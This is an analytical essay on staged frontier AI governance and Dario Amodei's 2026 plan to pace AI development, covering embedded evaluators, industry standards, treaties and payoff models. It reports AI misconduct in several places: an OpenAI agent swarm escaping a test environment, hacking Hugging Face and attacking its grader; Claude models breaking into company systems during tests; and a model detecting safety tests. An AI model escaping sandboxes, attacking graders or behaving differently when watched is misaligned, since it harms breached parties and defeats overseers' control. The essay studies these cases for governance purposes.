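# From company self-audits to industry standards to international agreements on frontier AI safety

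## Why safety efforts might be taken in stages

Frontier AI safety is the work of preventing the most capable AI models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or through people losing control of the models. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Each of these three companies publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but each has largely assessed its own safety work.

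Several proposals from 2026 would move beyond this in three stages. First, one developer opens its own practices to checking. Then the leading developers adopt shared standards, by agreement or under a law. Finally, governments, above all those of the United States and China, make agreements with one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed such a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he said the steps need not come strictly in order. Its aim is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

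The idea that companies begin and governments finish was already present in July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" and said that governments would have to step in to create standards and secure compliance. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, reasoned that dangerous capabilities can arise without warning, that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. They wanted a process for writing safety standards, reporting rules that let a regulator see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply, which could extend to requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a model. But calling self-regulation a first step does not settle how long it should last or whether it makes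 government regulation more likely, and the case for the staged proposals depends on both.

### Who checks, who sees, who can act

The kinds of checks and rules differ in who does the checking, who sees the result, and who can impose a consequence.

| | Who checks | Who sees the result | Who can impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | The developer's own staff | The developer, and anyone it chooses to tell | The developer |
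| Third-party evaluation | An outside organisation, usually testing the model from outside | The developer; the public, if the terms allow | The developer; customers and investors, if they hear of it |
| Embedded evaluation | An outside organisation with lasting, employee-like access | As above, plus the board or a government if the terms provide for it | The developer's management or board; a government, if findings reach it and it has the power |
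| Industry standard | Whoever the standard names | Fellow members, perhaps the public | Fellow members or a body they fund; customers and insurers |
| Law | A regulator, or auditors it accepts | The regulator and the courts | The regulator and the courts |
| Treaty | The parties' inspectors and intelligence services | The governments | The other parties, by retaliating or leaving |

The value of a self-audit is limited by the policy the company audits itself against. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of these policies, often called frameworks. OpenAI's first framework depended partly on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a phrase that two careful readers could apply differently. Frameworks also vary so much between companies that outsiders struggle to compare them. Companies can also rewrite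 their own frameworks. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), of the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that OpenAI added a clause in 2025 saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Third-party evaluators have mostly used an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, to test models before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) objects that this reveals little about how a developer uses its models internally, where some of the worst recent incidents began. An embedded evaluator can inspect the monitoring systems, read the incident reports and question the staff. The paper's options for publishing findings range from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report, and its options for escalating them range from no procedure to contacting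 a senior employee, the board or a government body. An evaluator with the weakest option in both cases could know a great deal and still be unable to act on it.

An industry standard is a requirement, and someone still has to check whether companies meet it. *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (Miles Brundage) defines a standard as a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". This raises some doubt about the order of the stages, because auditors need something to audit against, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. Before a shared standard exists, evaluators can examine whatever they like, but they can hold a company only to its own promises and existing law.

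### The case for starting with one company

A single company can act within a month, without waiting for legislation, agreement from rivals or cooperation from foreign governments. Charnock and colleagues report that in the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR worked for three weeks and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

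Early practice also teaches people what to measure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warned that regulators who cannot assess a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient. Companies have the models, so they are well placed to find out which measurements are meaningful. Brundage and colleagues add that early habits of access and disclosure act as "soft law", which shapes what formal oversight can later demand. There is some evidence for this in the EU, where the second draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI asked signatories for a safety and security framework. Pistillo notes that this framework had essentially the same core elements as the policies companies had first written for themselves.

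Another reason to proceed in stages is the difficulty of verification, which means confirming that another party is keeping a commitment. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the audited company, but neither of the top two levels is yet technically or organisationally feasible. A treaty between governments that distrust each other would need something near the top level. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, therefore recommends preparing verification measures now to keep the option of international cooperation open. Pilots inside willing companies are one way to develop the tools, but it is very uncertain whether skills learned there would carry over to a rival country's data centre.

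Amodei (2026) gives a more ambitious reason for going first in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top," in which one company shows that a careful practice is workable and the rest copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence. The argument is also more plausible for practices that are easy to copy than for slowing down, which requires a company to give up its lead. Amodei goes on to propose legislation in the same essay.

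### The case against

The oldest objection to companies acting alone on safety is that careful developers fall behind. Askell and colleagues argued seven years ago that a company that spends less on safety moves faster, which lowers its rivals' chances of coming first and gives them a reason to cut their own spending. Drug companies also gain from being early to market, but they don't compete to cut safety in this way. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety. A company that adopts stricter safety measures on its own does not raise that minimum for anyone else. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that if only some companies take part, responsible developers may be put at a disadvantage while the companies with the weakest safety practices continue to endanger the public.

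The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months in the model. It would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, chosen for the developers' joint benefit. When one developer adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Audits that do not limit speed do not slow the race at all, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. Extra safety work does not make up the difference either. If every developer put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, still far above the 4.1 percent under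 the common rule. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario, so these figures show the relative size of the effects and are not a forecast.

Another worry is that voluntary steps displace binding ones. A legislature may decide it can wait if it sees companies inviting inspectors in, and companies that write the first standards may base them on what they already do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He observes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the AI race, the company was leading it and preparing to go public.

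The record of earlier pledges gives the worry some support. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study, scored sixteen companies on the promises they had made to the American government since 2023. Only five earned credit for reporting safety evaluations. The study concluded that future commitments need clear definitions and public verification. But voluntary practice has sometimes influenced law. Europe's code is one case, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, may be another. Neither case shows what legislators would have done, or how soon, if companies had done nothing voluntarily.

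### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are invented. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation (here, pacing) more likely. One is trust, and the other four are changes to these payoffs: a bigger shared gain when both pace (the 3), a smaller loss for whoever paces alone (the 0), a smaller gain for whoever races alone (the 4), and a worse result when both race (the 1).

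Now suppose that a developer which races faces a probability *p* of detection and, on detection, a penalty *F*. Racing against a rival that paces is worth 4 − *pF* on average, so pacing is better if 3 > 4 − *pF*. Racing against a rival that also races is worth 1 − *pF*, so pacing is better if 0 > 1 − *pF*. Both conditions come to the same thing:

*pF* > 1

With a penalty of 3 and a detection probability of 0.25, the expected penalty is 0.75, and both developers race. Raising the detection probability to 0.5 increases the expected penalty to 1.5, and both developers pace.

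Next add an outside developer that has signed nothing, perhaps in another country, and that takes an amount *c* from any company that paces. Two pacing companies now get 3 − *c* each, and one that paces alone gets −*c*. The condition becomes:

*pF* > 1 + *c*

The second limit is at *c* = 2, where mutual pacing is worth 1 to each company, the same as racing. Above 2, the agreement leaves each company worse off than racing would, no matter how good the inspectors are or how heavy the fine is.

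| *p* | *F* | *c* | *pF* | Needed: more than | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Both pace |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Both pace |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Both pace |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 | Both would pace if bound, but neither would sign |

Evaluators raise *p*, enforceable standards raise *F*, and international agreements lower *c* by bringing the outside developer under similar limits. Brundage makes the same division when he says that governing frontier AI takes evidence and incentives as well as standards. Evidence corresponds to *p* and incentives to *F*.

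Because *p* and *F* multiply, a perfect evaluator gives no one a reason to stop racing unless there is also a penalty, and a ruinous fine has no effect if nobody can trigger it. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to introduce one before the other, but it does show what a developer can lose by going first. If A alone accepts evaluators and a penalty heavy enough to make it pace, B keeps racing and gets 4, while A gets 0 instead of 1. If A accepts the evaluators without the penalty, it keeps racing, and the only difference is that outsiders know more. That extra knowledge is most of the case for the first stage, but the example doesn't assign it a value.

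### What the example leaves out

A regulator can levy the fine within a country, but nobody can levy it between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two governments whose payoffs follow the same order as the ones above: 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival never answers, 2.5 when both pause, 1.0 when both race, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. The penalty for cheating here is that the rival starts racing again, which lowers the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. Undetected cheating gains 0.7 over pausing, and getting caught takes away 2.2, so a detection probability of about 32 percent is enough to deter it. This deterrence is thin, because at that probability a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 times in 100. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome even with monitoring, because the threat to resume racing, unlike a fine that applies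 whatever the other side does, does not deter a country that expects its rival to race regardless.

The example also assumes that racing endangers nobody. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states that would share the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system, and assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races. If the states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, racing alone is worth less to them than a joint pause, and each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If they think it would be even worse, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, it may find it rational to pause while the other sees a chance to overtake. The incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

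The payoff of 4 may be wrong in other ways. Askell and colleagues admit that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Verification could also lower the figure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a well-designed verified agreement would leave a defector less able to build a large lead. The value of *p* depends on instruments that may fail. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected safety tests about half the time, which makes its good behaviour in them hard to interpret.

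Finally, the example leaves out the cost of monitoring and the passage of time, which both matter in Gan's model. Computing power keeps growing while the two countries pause, so although the gap in capability stays fixed, a country that cheated could close it faster and faster. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months after two years of full compliance. Less warning time calls for more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving that cost, which practice inside willing companies might help to do, would keep the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

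## Amodei's three-step plan to slow frontier AI

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had asked for much less. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside organisation would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the release or reverse it. The scheme did not limit how fast a company could improve its models. Amodei thought tougher rules might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to write them yet.

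He also explained in June why Anthropic had until then asked for little regulation of developers beyond transparency. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early tend to target the wrong things. Anthropic had seen with its own safety framework that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95 percent of the compliance effort to items that hardly mattered while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list faster than a legislature can. This is a reason to prefer voluntary practice only while the dangers are unclear, and Amodei believed they had become clear by June.

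### Why he changed his mind

By September Amodei wanted to slow down the frontier itself, for two reasons. One is that AI now speeds up AI research. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models help build their successors. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems, which then do the same.

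The Institute for Progress reports, in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, that the length of software task models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling about every seven months. It also reports that in a long-running experiment at Anthropic, models working to a fixed time limit now clearly beat people at speeding up the training of a model. The evidence is thinner on research taste, meaning the judgement of which ideas deserve the effort. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). None of these figures measures the speed of AI research as a whole, because a team that writes code ten times faster may still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

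The other reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The agents also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

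Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same inclinations and more skill could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't treat the incident as one company's failure. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

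Amodei thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 had no good answer for how to use the extra time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He likens studying them for lessons about alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time now: alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model), more testing, and "operational excellence", which roughly means running a company's training and security without careless mistakes. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer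 to decide how society should use the technology.

The plan assumes that careful work is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that the same approach will work for much stronger ones. The extra year or two is most useful if lessons from current models carry over to their successors, which is uncertain.

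### Promises and requests

| Step | Who must act | What companies or governments promised in September | What Amodei only asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer | Anthropic committed itself, and OpenAI said it would do the same | Governments should require the other frontier developers to match |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier developers, with government support where the law stands in the way | Nothing | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
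| Global coordination | The American and other democratic governments, together with authoritarian ones | Nothing | Agreements whose terms each side can verify |

The evaluators would have desks, access badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams. They would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, and he cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. But bank supervisors have more power, because they act for public agencies that can fine a bank or restrict its business, whereas METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly said in *AI rivals found rare agreement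 on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, that independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to.

Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, and his account of how they connect supports this. He wants companies to write voluntary standards while legislatures work on binding ones, because laws take time, and he expects this to go better if evaluators are already inside the companies. Evaluators would therefore help with the later steps, but companies can draft standards and governments can negotiate before they arrive. Getting evaluators into every company also depends on the later steps, because Anthropic can admit them only to its own offices, and a developer that refuses them will keep refusing until a government compels it.

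When Amodei restated the plan in November, the second step differed slightly. In September, companies would coordinate, with government support for the parts that competition law makes difficult. The November version said democratic governments and industry would "work together to govern the pace of AI".

### What a limit on progress could apply to

Suppose that the developers in democratic countries did agree to limit their rate of progress. They would still need to decide what to measure.

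One option is to use capability checkpoints. A developer whose model reached a certain level, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack alone, would have to show that its safeguards had kept up before going further. Amodei prefers this option, which targets the capabilities people fear. But those capabilities are hard to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". A developer also can't be certain what a model can do until after training it, so a rule that blocks training at a checkpoint has to rely on a prediction.

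Computing power is easier to count, because it takes chips and electricity. The bluntest version appears in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes a temporary pause in which companies could spend computing power only on running the models they already have. A milder version would cap the amount that goes into training. How much would a cap slow a developer down? ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's computing power, so giving up a large share costs less ground than one might expect. If a developer's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and a cap lets it keep a fraction *f*, the cap sets it back by

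*d* = log(1/*f*) / log(*g*) years.

If *g* is 4, for illustration, losing half its compute sets the developer back six months, and losing three quarters sets it back a year. To slow down by the year or two that Amodei wants, it would have to give up between 75 and 94 percent. A cap would therefore set back a country that fears losing its lead by fairly little, but it would also do little to slow AI development. The formula assumes that progress depends only on the compute used for training. A cap that left researchers less compute for experiments would slow the developer more, while better algorithms would let it recover some of the loss.

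The remaining candidate is AI-driven AI research. Developers could agree to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, or to restrict how much of the research a model does without people. Either limit would directly address the cause of the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. But such research is nearly invisible from outside the company, because the same model on the same computers might be fixing a bug or designing its successor. The case for embedded evaluators is strongest here, since they could look at the records of what the model was doing.

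### Four levels of agreement with rival governments

Amodei ranks the possible agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or helping users make them. Neither side wants terrorists to have such weapons, so each would give up little. But even this ban has a bad precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. A ban would be more convincing as a limit on what companies let their customers do than on what governments do themselves.

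At the next level, governments would commit to testing models before release for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, perhaps through a global standards body. A rival government can check part of this without permission, because it can usually get a released model and repeat the tests. It can't do this with models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. Full pacing, or even a pause, is the hardest, and would require the participating governments to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. The Indian Express reports that a full global pause remains unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify.

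The AI Futures Project puts its options for the United States in nearly the opposite order. It would begin with a temporary pause, because that is the simplest to enforce, and move later to finer controls that work better if governments execute them well. Both orders can be right, since Amodei's follows how much a government would have to give up and the AI Futures Project's follows how easily a regulator could tell whether companies were complying. A speed limit could be easier for governments to agree to than a pause but harder to check, because inspectors would have to work out whether training was too fast, whereas any frontier training during a pause would be a violation.

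### The missile comparison

Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers to show why rivals might accept one. A nuclear deterrent requires enough missiles to survive a first strike and retaliate. Beyond that number, more missiles increase the potential destruction but add little security, so both sides could stop building and lose little. He argues that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" similarly gives up relatively little strategic advantage and may make everyone a good deal safer.

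The comparison holds for relative position. Suppose China is six months behind the United States, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months, and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If both halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China would need twelve months to reach the United States' current level.

It also gives some protection against cheating. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of full speed and the follower secretly carries on at full speed, the follower catches up after

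*t* = 6 / (1 − *s*) months.

A cheat would catch up in twelve months if the leader moved at half speed, thirty months if the leader moved at four fifths of full speed, and six months if the leader stopped. A mild speed limit leaves much more time to notice cheating than a pause does, but gives less time for safety research. The formula leaves out acceleration, so a cheat whose models were improving themselves could catch up sooner.

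The comparison is weaker on the value of an advantage. Once a country can retaliate, a few hidden missiles on the other side change little. Amodei doesn't describe a similar point in AI, after which a larger lead stops mattering much. In his June essay he wrote that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, a country keeps gaining as its lead in AI grows, so it also keeps gaining from cheating.

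A speed limit on AI would also be hard to verify, because satellites can't photograph the rate at which a model improves as they could missile silos. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count, and both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile. An AI agreement that capped training compute would invite a similar workaround, with developers looking for algorithms that get more out of each chip. The missile treaties show that rivals can agree to stop at roughly their current positions, but those treaties limited something countable, and a speed limit on AI would need an equivalent.

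### First reactions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards and said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Altman also said progress should be slower than it could be, because safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and monitoring take significant resources. This implies that a company slows down as a by-product of doing its safety work properly, whereas Amodei also wants a limit on the rate of progress.

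Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably does not treat as an endorsement of the plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a substantial disagreement with Amodei, because holding back releases does not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk notes, and it leaves the strongest models inside the companies, where AI research takes place. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

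Within days of publication, the heads of several rival companies supported the plan, but President Trump, whose government would have to carry out much of the rest of it, opposed it. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports. China's state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, however, the White House reached an accord with developers that, Amodei notes, advocated steps similar to his first one.

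Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would together set the standards and pace for everyone, with a waiver from antitrust law. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown possible in theory, but called the necessary coordination between companies and countries "highly unrealistic". She suggested making developers more responsible for the risks they create and restricting their access to electricity and water, neither of which depends on rivals trusting one another.

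### The November essay

Amodei published the second part on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. It outlines legislation and lists measures that Anthropic had begun taking voluntarily. The table pairs each of the five principles with Anthropic's nearest equivalent, drawing on the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic does now |
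|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents | Publishes reports on the risks of its models |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outside organisations test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks, and let regulators block a model | Has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse |
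| Embedded evaluators | Make every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | Has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks |

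The rules would apply only to frontier developers. Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. He opposes letting a company escape liability for harm by showing that it followed the rules. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than a hundred others are to follow. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

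The biggest change since June is when a regulator could step in. The June proposal gave the government power over the release of a model. The November proposal would also let it stop a company from training a model or using it internally, subject to a set administrative procedure, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes in an otherwise hostile column. The change follows from Amodei's reasoning in September. A model can speed up AI research or break out of a test before any customer has seen it, so the aviation scheme would have acted too late. His foreign policy also changed. In June he wanted a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and attract other countries over time. The later essays keep the chip restrictions but add direct agreements with the adversaries.

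Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. A 60-day wait would let at most six new models a year help build their successors, a 90-day wait at most four, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait at most 26. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters' observation that the company's wait is far shorter than the one it wants in law. If companies produce only a few major models a year anyway, the limit would do little at first, but it would matter more as development cycles got shorter.

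The proposed waits have two gaps. They limit how often a new model can be put to work, but not how much each model improves on the last, and older models can stay in use in the meantime. They would also apply only to a "much more capable" model, so a developer might avoid them by making many small improvements. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His second claim seems too strong, because the capability thresholds could prevent that acceleration if a regulator set them low enough. But Amodei has proposed no values for the thresholds, so nobody can say whether they would.

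Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the risk to Anthropic, but six weeks is short compared with the year or two he hopes to gain, and it delays only one company. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before the essay appeared.

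Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

### Whether any of it binds

Critics of the September plan often complained that only its first step committed anyone to anything. Even that commitment was weak, because Anthropic had no legal duty to admit evaluators and would face no legal penalty for asking them to leave. The voluntary measures announced in November are looser still, since Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. He thinks nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that ignores good practice can endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

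It is therefore reasonable to judge the plan partly by what Anthropic does to get such a law passed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in the November essay, but says the company had so far backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have displaced some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei proposed nearly the opposite a month later. He has since promised that getting as much of the five principles as possible into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, and suggests that someone test this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

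The main developers already test their models before release, and most also let outsiders test them, but Mowshowitz doubts that the tests or audits have any real consequences. He also does not see how a law could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or Anthropic would find difficult to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, but really uses its own separate framework.

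This is convincing about present practice but less so about the proposed law, which would let a regulator block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In the earlier worked example, that would be a heavy penalty, and the weak point would become detection. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. If so, a regulator would often lack the evidence to block a model, and dangerous models would go ahead with official approval. A lenient or captured regulator could produce the same result. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

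Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence because they do not have to rely on a test that the model may recognise. Mowshowitz calls the commitment to admit them excellent, but reports that the companies have not yet given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

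## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since 2023, developers have loosened the promises that outside evaluators can hold them to.

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to release a model with dangerous capabilities until it had matching safeguards, and to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

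Version 3 of the policy, from early 2026, commits the company to less. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose complaints Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new text as a plan, since the company can change it at any time. He thinks the most important parts are a risk report every three to six months, a roadmap of future safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board or the trust that appoints some of the directors can veto a big advance in capability.

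OpenAI's clause of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions restrict the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An evaluator inside OpenAI could examine some of the reasoning behind that decision, but not how well the rival had protected its own system.

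### Risk reports, and METR's reviews of them

A risk report states what a company believes about the models it already has, which gives outsiders more definite claims to dispute than a framework does. Anthropic piloted this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

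Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had on 15 July. A self-audit like this can contain bad news. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that nobody there had noticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, an instance in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them.

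A company's own audit can miss serious incidents, as Anthropic's did last summer. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins by Claude. In August, while collecting transcripts to send to METR, it discovered that the search had skipped a set of them. Those contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as bad. METR's staff didn't find the fourth break-in themselves, but Anthropic might not have found it if it hadn't had to prepare material for them.

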